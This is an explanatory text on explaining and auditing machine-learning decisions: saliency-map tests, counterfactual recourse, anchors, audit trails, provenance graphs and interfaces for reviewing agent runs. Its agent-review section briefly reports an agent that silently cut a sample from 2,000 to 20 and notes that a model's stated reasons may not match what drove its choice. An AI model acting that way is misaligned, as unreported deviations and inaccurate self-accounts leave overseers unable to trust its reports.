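The result in the last row occurs because both methods multiply by the input. For a white digit on a black background, they give zero everywhere except on the digit, whatever the gradients are, so even an untrained network produces a map in the shape of the digit. The signed scores did change in the test, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But many heat maps show only the size of each score, not its sign, and a viewer could easily mistake such a map from an untrained network for a real explanation.

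Other researchers disputed the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. The paper used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. According to the paper, these results gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. Pictures of a single object probably made the original test harder to pass, since a map that merely follows edges will highlight that object whatever the network's weights are. Still, a method whose maps hardly change when the whole network is randomized is a poor tool for debugging a network that classifies such pictures.

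Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but some later work takes it to show more. Even a map of random speckles would pass if the speckles changed with the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own network, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the network uses.

### Comparison with radiologists

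Researchers can also judge heat maps by comparing them with experts' markings. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, did this for seven methods and ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and medical devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task to show how well people agree. The researchers measured how much each heat map overlapped the reference outline and whether the map's hottest point fell inside it, which they called a hit. They included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

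Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was still about a quarter lower than the second group's on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower, and was generally larger for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For consolidation and collapsed lung tissue, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference more than the radiologists did. An accurate network could also produce a poor map. For medical devices, the network scored 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the map's hottest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

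Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the researchers concluded the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. That conclusion is sound for a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but it is weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the network. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a misplaced map may come from the heat map method or from the network. If a network detects a disease from something outside the lungs, a faithful map will miss the area the radiologists outlined.

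### Tests on vision-language models

Both studies examined image classifiers, but many newer evaluations examine vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. In the deletion test, a common method, researchers blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. In the insertion test, they add those pixels to a blank image and measure how much the probability recovers.

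*Saliency-R1* (2026) ran both tests on the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each of three datasets, and found its own heat map method as good as or better than Grad-CAM and several others. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) also reports the best results for its own method. The paper's figures vary widely between models. Deleting the 10% of pixels ranked highest by CAM, an older method, lowered the log-probability of the word being explained by 0.87 in one model and by 0.16 in another. The second model may rely less on the image, or CAM may describe that model less well, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. As with LIME and SHAP, the altered inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data, which is one reason the paper deletes only small areas.

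A ranking of methods also doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined this by asking models yes/no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart was enlarged. They then covered each of 256 patches of the X-ray in turn and recorded how the model's preference for its answer changed. They compared these changes with heat maps made from attention weights, the numbers that control how much the model draws on each part of its input.

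For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, and for the general model Qwen3-VL it was −0.12, so the highlighted patches tended very slightly to matter less. Integrated Gradients also correlated negatively with the size of the changes. On a second dataset, the correlations for the MedGemma attention maps were about +0.06. It is safest to conclude that the maps contained almost no information about which patches mattered, not that they reliably highlighted the wrong ones. One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was very little influence to map.

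Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's heat map inside the radiologists' outlines. This figure is weaker evidence against the heat maps than it appears, because one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers used as controls reached only about 21%, although both passed the tests. The comparison with random locations is stronger evidence. For the basic MedGemma model, attention covered the radiologists' boxes less (0.037) than it covered boxes shifted or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052).

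A poor heat map doesn't prove that the model ignored the right region. Sadanandan and Behzadan could not see the attention weights of the X-ray model CheXagent, so they covered the box radiologists had drawn and, for comparison, a random area of the same size. Covering the box made no clear difference on one dataset but a large difference on another. All of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

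### Where and why

Even a perfectly accurate heat map would show only where the model was sensitive, not which property of that region the model used or why that property favoured the outcome. Models that behave differently can also have identical scores, as with the two risk models that used only age. For example, at (2, 3), the functions x₁ × x₂ and 1.5x₁ + x₂ both output 6 and have Integrated Gradients scores of 3 and 3, but setting x₁ to zero reduces the product to 0 and the sum to 3.

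DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays in the same way as several early published systems. The 408 X-rays of Covid patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 others came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, as a sign of Covid. When tested on X-rays from Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.

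The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently also the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Highlighting a letter does not explain why it is connected with Covid. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Grad-CAM highlighted the letter "R" on a Covid patient's X-ray, and the researchers could only suggest reasons. Newer machines might print the letter more often, or hospitals in a badly affected region might use such machines. Covid patients also often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the letter on the detector.

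DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. When they swapped the letters between a Covid X-ray and a non-Covid X-ray, the predicted odds of Covid moved with the letters, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an X-ray raised the predicted odds, which confirmed that the networks used the patient's position. These edits showed which features of the images affected the predictions, which the heat maps alone could not do.

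A highlight on the lungs would not have settled the question either. The network might be using cloudy areas caused by disease, or a difference in brightness between two hospitals' machines. Some shortcuts have no particular location. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, even on images from other hospitals. If Covid is more common in one sex in the data, a network can exploit that without using any mark that would look suspicious to a viewer. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that its own maps highlighted the lower lungs but also wires, tubes and annotations, which it describes as possible shortcuts.

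### Faults that heat maps have helped to find

Heat maps have been most useful for suggesting what to test next. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. The researchers then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and it reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

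The errors, the counts and the retraining established that the network used gender, which the maps alone could not do because a face has many other properties. In the Covid study, too, the maps highlighted letters and the researchers then tested the network by swapping them. In both cases the researchers had access to the network and many images in which to look for a pattern.

Someone with a single X-ray has less information, but can still query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If a heat map highlights a letter in the corner, a doctor can cover the letter and run the model again.

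## What would have changed the decision

Covering a letter on an X-ray tests one change to the input, while a counterfactual explanation gives a person the result of searching through many. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender tells someone who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

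The loan applicant with 75 points has three marks against her, so there are three single changes to try.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No high debt | 25 | Approve |
| No missed payment | 35 | Approve |
| Longer credit history | 70 | Decline |

The first two changes reverse the refusal, so both are valid counterfactual explanations. Only the first is usable advice, because she can pay off the debt but the missed payment is in the past.

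### How the search works

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the output the person wants, x is the person's actual data and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The method raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

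Suppose a risk score equals a person's debt in thousands of pounds, the lender approves scores up to 50, and an applicant owes £60,000. If each £10,000 of change counts as a distance of 1, the best answer is £55,000 when λ is 0.01, £50,500 when it is 0.1 and £50,050 when it is 1. As λ rises, the answer approaches the £50,000 limit but never goes below it, so the advice leaves almost no margin.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

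d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between people's values for that input and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds, years and exam marks on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the answers included grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6, both impossible. With the distance above, the answers kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam score and, for the two Black students, also their race.

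Yes/no inputs need a further adjustment. If fewer than half of all applicants have missed a payment, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation instead. Suppose half of all applicants have high debt and a tenth have missed a payment. Removing the debt then counts as a distance of 2 and removing the missed payment as 3.3, so the method reports the debt. If the frequencies were reversed, it would report the missed payment, which the applicant could not act on.

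The lender needs the model to run this search, but the explanation contains only facts about the applicant and the resulting decision. She doesn't have to know that the formula contains an interaction, nor does a student have to know the 941 weights of the grade network. Wachter and colleagues consider this a major advantage because it avoids the difficulty of explaining a complicated model and most of the risk to trade secrets. Some risk remains because every counterfactual reveals something about where the decision changes, so they assume a reasonable limit on how many a company has to provide.

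The method is less suitable for images, because the same search finds changes to a photograph that people can barely see but that give it a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues concluded that an altered input has to be possible as well as close to the original, and that researchers would need a better description of what real images look like before they could rely on counterfactuals for images.

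### Advice that a person can follow

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that are within their control. Their method looks for the set of changes a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) contains only the changes that are possible for that person. For example, it can rule out becoming younger, and allow gaining a doctorate but not losing one. The method uses integer programming, a technique for optimising over discrete choices, and returns either the easiest successful change or a proof that none exists. An ordinary search for counterfactuals can't supply that proof, because it might have missed a solution. The proof works only for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The loan formula is not linear, but it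 is small enough to check by hand. If the applicant could not reduce her debt, the only change left would be a longer history, and she would have no recourse.

Ustun and colleagues applied the method to models that predict credit card defaults among 30,000 people. Forcing a model to use fewer inputs hardly affected its accuracy but left some people with no recourse. The cause was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Recording only recent defaults instead would solve the problem. A similar change would help the loan applicant. If the lender counted only payments missed in the last two years, her second counterfactual would become advice to wait.

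The difficulty of a change can be measured in percentiles of the population. In one study, the median young adult had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles to get approval from a model trained without anyone under 35, compared with 14 for a model trained on everyone.

The results depend on someone deciding correctly what people can change. In that experiment, the researchers treated every input except age and number of dependants as changeable. The resulting list for a 28-year-old included two changes that a lender could hardly recommend to her: reducing her past late payments from one to zero, and being 60 to 89 days late one more time.

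Inputs can also affect one another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, which brings the total to $225,000. The salary counterfactual ignores this effect, so its $25,000 rise is two and a half times as large as necessary.

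Ignoring such links can also make advice fail. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation suggested a higher altitude. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so the predicted yield may not improve. The researchers prove that making exactly the listed changes is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed inputs don't affect other inputs. They propose working out the consequences of possible actions first, then choosing the one that would work with the least effort. This requires a causal model of how the inputs influence each other. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to the more realistic case in which nobody knows that model completely.

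Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, because accurate causal models are hard to build and a person checking a file for errors doesn't need one. This reasoning holds for finding mistakes, since a typing error in one field doesn't change the others, but an explanation without causes doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do next.

A decision usually has several valid counterfactuals. Of the seven other combinations of inputs in the loan model, six lead to approval, and two of those require only one change. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set, and Ustun and colleagues list the easiest change for each combination of inputs. Someone still has to decide how long the list is and what counts as easy. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that leaving these choices to decision makers gives them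 unchecked power. It also criticises the assumption that an input matters only to the decision at hand. The applicant could get the loan by emptying her pension savings to clear her debt, but this might leave her worse off.

### Whether the advice survives retraining

Clearing a debt can take years, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. According to *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020), advice to make the smallest possible change is the most likely to fail. The search for that change stops just past the point where the decision flips, so if retraining moves that point slightly, the applicant can be refused again. In the loan case, suppose retraining lowers the limit from 50 to 30. An applicant who cleared her debt would score 25 and still be approved, but one who waited for her missed payment to expire would score 35 and be refused.

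Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often advice still works after a model changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, generated advice with several methods, and tested it on 200 altered versions of each network. The alterations included different random starting points, resampled data and different architectures. Advice from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in 52.1% of cases on HELOC, a FICO credit dataset, and in 58.6% to 67.8% on the other three.

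Of the changes made to the networks, resampling the training data had the largest effect, but it changed only 4.9% of predictions on average. The advice fails much more often because following it puts people close to the decision boundary, where similar models are most likely to give different predictions.

Newer methods search for advice that will last. The table shows the HELOC results, with the size of the change averaged over all inputs and measured in median absolute deviations.

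| Method | How it chooses the advice | Still valid | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Smallest change | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the network's weights | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests retrained copies of the network | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | Moves towards a training example with stable predictions nearby | 100.0% | 0.96 |
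| RobX, strict setting | The same, with a higher stability threshold | 100.0% | 1.37 |

BetaRCE and RobX make the advice reliable by recommending changes at least twice as large. APΔS seems to avoid the need for larger changes, but it did much worse on a breast cancer dataset, where only 58.5% of its advice still worked across all model updates and 11% after retraining from a new random starting point. Its formal guarantee covers only small changes to the weights, and retraining can change them a great deal. The percentages are not estimates of how often real lenders' advice fails, because the updates were simulated on numerical data and Kostrzewa and Zięba did not check whether anyone could carry out the recommended changes.

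People may also follow advice imperfectly, for example by paying off slightly less than the stated amount. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats tolerance of such deviations as a separate kind of robustness. An explanation can allow for them by giving a range instead of a single target, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that computes regions of valid counterfactuals.

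A lender can also solve the problem without a better algorithm. Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract in which the company promises the desired outcome to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This would protect the applicant against any update, including kinds that researchers have not simulated, but the lender might have to approve someone whom its new model rates as a bad risk.

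### Rules that hold a decision in place

Some explanations describe what keeps a decision the same. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed explaining an output with an anchor, a short rule that almost guarantees it. The later Anchors method searches for such rules using two measures, precision and coverage, which *MAnchors* (2025) defines formally. Precision is how often the output stays the same when the rule holds, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Anchors looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold, which is 95% by default.

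If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the rules that fit the applicant with 75 points compare as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short history | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High debt and missed payment | 1 | 0.25 |
| High debt and short history | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment and short history | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

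Two rules reach the threshold, and "high debt and missed payment" covers more people. It is also the lender's whole decision rule, because the lender declines everyone who satisfies it and nobody else. A single rule seldom describes a real model completely. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that Anchors could produce rules with fairly high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex model.

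Unlike a sufficient reason, an anchor may have exceptions. As *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out, an anchor's precision generally can't be calculated exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. The estimate therefore depends on who is in the sample. If 96% of the sampled people with high debt had also missed a payment, "high debt" alone would pass the 95% threshold, and the explanation would leave out the missed payment even though the refusal depended on it.

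An anchor is also weak as advice, because it lists conditions that were enough for a refusal, and an applicant who no longer meets them may still be refused for another reason. If the lender also refused people with low incomes, "high debt and missed payment" would still have a precision of 1, but a low-income applicant who cleared her debt would be refused again.

### Similar past cases

A lender can also point to another customer. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, call this a factual explanation and contrast it with three kinds that alter the person's own data. The loan applicant could receive any of the four:

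- **Factual:** another customer with high debt and a missed payment also got a refusal.
- **Counterfactual:** without the high debt, she would have got the loan.
- **Semifactual:** even with a long credit history, she would still have got a refusal.
- **Alterfactual:** whatever her postcode, nothing would have changed, because the formula does not use it.

The semifactual could save her from waiting years for a longer history that would not help. The factual explanation is easy to understand and shows that the lender treated someone else the same way. But one matching case doesn't show which of the shared facts mattered, and a lender that chooses the case can choose one that makes its decisions look consistent.

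This form of explanation also discloses information about somebody else. Three yes/no facts do not identify anyone, but the HELOC data have 20 inputs per person, and someone who knows the customer could recognise a record that detailed. Wachter and colleagues cite privacy as an advantage of counterfactuals, which need not disclose anyone else's data. This holds only if the method generates the altered input. Karimi and colleagues note that some methods take it from the dataset, in which case the "nearest approved applicant" is a real customer. A lender can avoid this by inventing a typical case, as some methods do, but an invented case is not evidence of how the lender treated anyone.

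### What counterfactuals leave unanswered

Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for decision subjects, and they are the best of these forms for answering "What can I do?" The recommendation is sound if the changes are possible for that person, account for the links between inputs, and still work when the person applies again. The smallest change that would have altered the decision may not meet these conditions.

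Counterfactuals are much less useful for judging fairness. In the grade experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that their predictions depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network had produced their predictions. A white student who saw only her own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race mattered. Similarly, Mertes and colleagues point out that telling a loan applicant that a higher income would have helped does not rule out an effect of skin colour. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and say that large-scale statistical analysis is better for finding systematic bias.

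Comparing the changes different people would need to make can reveal differences that no single explanation shows. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on German loan data without using sex as an input, and found that it could still be harder for one sex than the other to change the decision, even when men and women had similar predicted risks. A woman who received only her own list of changes could not know that a comparable man had an easier one.

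Counterfactuals are more useful for checking personal data. Wachter and colleagues point out that a company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and a counterfactual shows that person which ones to check first. But this works only if the explanation includes the incorrect item. Suppose the missed payment in the applicant's file is really another customer's. If the lender tells her only that she would have got the loan without the high debt, she won't learn that it recorded a missed payment.

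A method that gives only usable advice will leave out whatever a loan applicant can't change, including her past payments and race. She would need to see those inputs to find an error or suspect discrimination. A lender could meet both needs by providing two lists, one of changes she can make and one of all the facts that would have reversed the decision if they had been different. The second list would show her a missed payment, for example, so that she could dispute it.

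## Audit trails: recording how a decision was reached

An applicant can dispute a missed payment on the lender's list, but settling whose payment it was requires looking up who entered it and from which document. That information belongs in an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the data, model version, steps and human actions behind a decision.

### What happened and why

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo and Guha, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations identify the inputs that influenced a model's output. Trace-based explanations describe how the whole system arrived at a result, including which data it used and how it prepared that data. A trace can therefore expose a wrong input, such as another customer's missed payment.

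A trail doesn't by itself explain why a model turned its inputs into a particular output. With the loan formula this hardly matters, because anyone who has the three marks, the formula and the limit can redo the calculation. With a large neural network, the trail would contain the inputs and the output but nothing in between that a person could follow. The trail would still be useful, because a post hoc method has to run on the model that made the decision. If a lender retrains its model every month and keeps no old versions, SHAP scores computed after a complaint will describe a different model.

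Many business systems already keep logs, but these often omit the most important information, which is how a decision was reached. James Alan Miller, an editor at TechTarget, writes that an event log shows who approved what and when, while a fuller record also shows what evidence was available, what the AI did with it, and what the reviewer saw, accepted or changed. His main example is hiring, where software may interview a candidate and summarise the answers for a recruiter. A log could accurately record that the recruiter rejected the candidate at 10:31 without showing whether the recruiter had read the answers or only the summary.

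### What a usable trail holds

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) requires any text that an AI system contributes to a decision to be linked to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits. TechTarget's checklist adds the original evidence, signs of uncertainty, the rules that applied and the person responsible for the final decision. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for evidence of human oversight that includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and what triggers an intervention. It notes that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. If the system is an agent, a model that chooses its own steps and calls other software known as tools, the trail also needs to record every tool call and its result.

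Here is an invented audit trail for the applicant with 75 points. In this version, the lender also uses a language model to summarise each file for the loan officer.

| Time | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 16:40 | Data entry | Clerk 14 adds a missed payment to the applicant's file. Source: scanned letter L-881, about account 30624471 |
| 3 March, 10:05:01 | Inputs | Account 30624417. High debt: yes (credit report of 1 March). Missed payment: yes (L-881). Short history: yes (account file) |
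| 3 March, 10:05:02 | Score | Formula version 3.2. Score 75, limit 50. Result: decline |
| 3 March, 10:05:06 | Summary | Language model, version of 12 January, prompt template 7. Two tool calls: credit report, account file. Full text of both results and of the summary |
| 3 March, 10:31 | Review | Officer 22 opens the score and the summary, but not L-881. Makes no changes and confirms the refusal |
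| 3 March, 10:33 | Notice | Refusal letter to the applicant, template 5 |

The last two digits of the account numbers are the wrong way round, so letter L-881 is about another customer. Without the missed payment, the formula gives 35 and the lender approves the loan. The audit trail revealed the error, but someone still had to rerun the formula to find out that the error changed the decision.

The review entry shows that Officer 22 never saw the document that mattered, which may count against the lender. In August 2026 the National Law Review reported that a European data protection authority had fined a platform company after complaints from 171 people. The company's system had deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without anyone assessing the cases. The company can still appeal. The article advises businesses to document any human review, and warns that routinely approving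 a system's recommendations is unlikely to satisfy the law. A detailed trail can therefore show whether a review was real or a formality.

Moghaddam would use such records to block unsupported claims before they reach the file. In his design, a language model drafts the reasons for a decision, and a separate program with fixed rules rejects any claim that has no link to approved evidence, unless the draft marks it as an assumption for a person to approve. He supports the design with worked examples, not a trial. He acknowledges that a claim linked to evidence can still be wrong. For example, the program could accept a false claim that "the applicant missed a payment" if it linked to a real letter from an approved source.

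### Provenance graphs and execution traces

A table is enough for six entries, but for longer processes many systems store the trail as a provenance graph, a network that shows where each piece of data came from. The usual standard is W3C PROV, which has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that happened to data, and an agent is the person or software responsible. Labelled links between nodes show that an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, or an activity *was associated with* an agent.

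In the loan case, the scoring step used the missed-payment field to generate the score. The data entry, which was associated with Clerk 14, used letter L-881 to generate that field. An investigator can follow these links back from the refusal to the letter. The lender can also follow them forward to find every other decision that used the wrong field, such as a lower limit on the applicant's credit card.

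Software developers more often keep execution traces. A trace divides a run into timed operations and records which operation started which, so it forms a tree. This makes it easy to find the step that failed or took too long. But a trace doesn't necessarily show which data a step used, and one operation can start another without passing it any data.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended W3C PROV to cover AI agents. Their graph adds prompts, responses, tool runs and model calls, and connects them to the ordinary computing steps around them. They demonstrated it on a metal 3D printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part layer by layer. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of different control settings, a program scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice affects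 the next, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the part.

To find the origin of the agent's decision about a layer, a query follows the graph backwards:

1. The decision leads to the tool run that generated it.
2. The tool run leads to what it used: the scores, the predicted control results and the decision about the previous layer.
3. The scores lead to the evaluation program, and the control results to the physics model.
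4. The physics model leads to the sensor data for that layer.
5. The sensor data lead to the program that collected them and to the experiment settings that the scientist entered.

Another query retrieves the exact prompt and response behind a surprising choice. If a sensor failure caused the error, the investigator will find faulty data at step 4. If the data were sound, the response is the most likely source of the error.

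The previous layer's decision also has a history, so the full ancestry of a decision about layer 1,000 includes 999 earlier decisions. The graph shows that the agent received the scores and the previous decision, but not which of them determined its choice. The response may contain the model's stated reasons, but these may not match what produced the choice. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They showed which questions investigators can answer with the graph, using a workflow that imitates the printing process. The live sensor link was still unfinished, and they did not measure how often investigators found real faults by using the graph.

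### Making changes detectable

A lender that faces a complaint has a motive to edit its own records. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a page by a company that sells logging software, lists three common protections against such edits: hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes "Clerk 14" to "Clerk 15" in the first row of the loan trail, the hash of that row no longer matches the copy in the second row.

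A lender that controls the whole log could recompute every later hash and hide the change. To prevent this, it can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. A digital signature shows which person or system approved an entry.

A Merkle root is a single hash that covers many records. The system hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. To prove that one record belongs to a set of a million, the lender needs to supply only about 20 other hashes. It could therefore prove to an applicant that her trail is unaltered without showing her anyone else's.

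These techniques reveal changes made after an entry was written, but not whether the entry was true in the first place, so a hash chain would preserve the clerk's mistake.

### Timelines, trees and panels

How easily people can use a trail depends on how software displays it. A timeline helps people find out when something happened, and a graph helps them find out where it came from. Neither is ideal for someone who returns to a long agent run and doesn't yet know what to look for. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Atlas*. They first interviewed 12 researchers who use agents, one of whom had discovered only by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

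Atlas displays a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the recorded reason for each. Clicking a step opens a card that describes what the agent did and which papers, experiments or findings resulted. Users can also view the steps in order, or arrange the outputs as a list, timeline, table, graph, plot or set of clusters.

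Suh and colleagues compared Atlas with a standard chat window and file viewer. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two agent runs of about 84 minutes, one in each interface. An average run contained 170 outputs, 22 postponed options and 6 ruled-out ones. The median rating for understanding what the agent had decided and why was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window. Atlas also reduced workload from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The chat transcript contained the same postponed and ruled-out options, so the improvement came from how Atlas presented the information.

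These ratings are self-reported and don't show whether participants understood the decisions correctly. Three of the 14 preferred the chat window for keeping track of where they were, and two of those three said they were still learning the new interface.

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that watches a person explore a data dashboard and offers help without being asked. Every 15 seconds, it considers the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity, then helps, asks whether help is wanted, or stays silent. Its Audit panel has an entry for each intervention. In the paper's example, a user says that 70% of the people in a chart are Black when the chart shows 35%. The entry lists the figure on the screen, the spoken figure and the cursor position, followed by SpotMe's interpretation, the help it considered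 and its reason for acting.

The panel also includes many of the moments when SpotMe decided to stay silent. Few logs record such decisions, because nothing visible happens. In a study with 16 people, three thought SpotMe was delayed or waiting for a question until they saw these entries. All 16 agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked. A lender could likewise record checks that found nothing, such as a fraud search with no match, so that an auditor can tell them apart from checks that nobody ran.

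Five participants could see what SpotMe had sensed and what it had concluded about them, but still questioned how it had got from one to the other. One read on the panel that her behaviour suggested confusion and asked, "How would it know I'm confused?"

### Filtered Decision Logs

When an agent consults several sources, a user may want to know which of them shaped its answer. In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services propose a panel that ranks the sources, called a Filtered Decision Log. It appears beside the answer and contains a short rationale, readable extracts from the sources, and a label of High, Medium or Low for each source. Users can exclude a source and run the agent again.

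The researchers use a separate program to analyze the execution trace rather than asking the agent which sources it used, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. The program rebuilds the run as a tree, finds every tool result, and lists the reasoning steps above each result. It then converts the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. The program uses these similarities and the shape of the tree to calculate four signals for each source. In the table, n is the number of reasoning steps above the source.

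| Signal | How the program calculates it | Usual weight | Weight if n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer similarity | Similarity between the source and the final answer | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average relevancy | Average similarity between the source and the n steps | 0.30 | 0 |
| Persistence | Share of the n steps whose similarity to the source is above 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Structural proximity | 1 / (1 + n) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

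The score is the weighted sum of the signals. A score of at least 0.70 is labeled High, and a score below 0.40 is labeled Low. If a source has no reasoning steps above it, its average relevancy and persistence are zero, so its score could not exceed 0.50 under the usual weights. The program therefore divides the combined weight of those two signals, 0.50, between the other two in their existing ratio of four to one, which gives the weights in the last column.

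In the main example, an agent gives career advice to a fictional student. His grades and projects suggest a job in data analysis, but his social media activity suggests an interest in public policy. The agent recommends becoming a policy analyst. The social media profile has a similarity of 0.68 to the answer and no reasoning steps above it, so its score is

0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.74

This puts it first, with the label High. The project portfolio scores 0.66, the academic records 0.60, a personality test 0.56 and job market data 0.37.

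Only one of the four signals measured the profile's content. Average relevancy and persistence had no weight, and structural proximity is always 1 when n is 0, which adds 0.20 to the score of any source where n is 0, even one irrelevant to the answer. The shape of the trace also affects the label. If the profile had five reasoning steps above it and the same similarity of 0.68 to each, it would score 0.69 and be labelled Medium.

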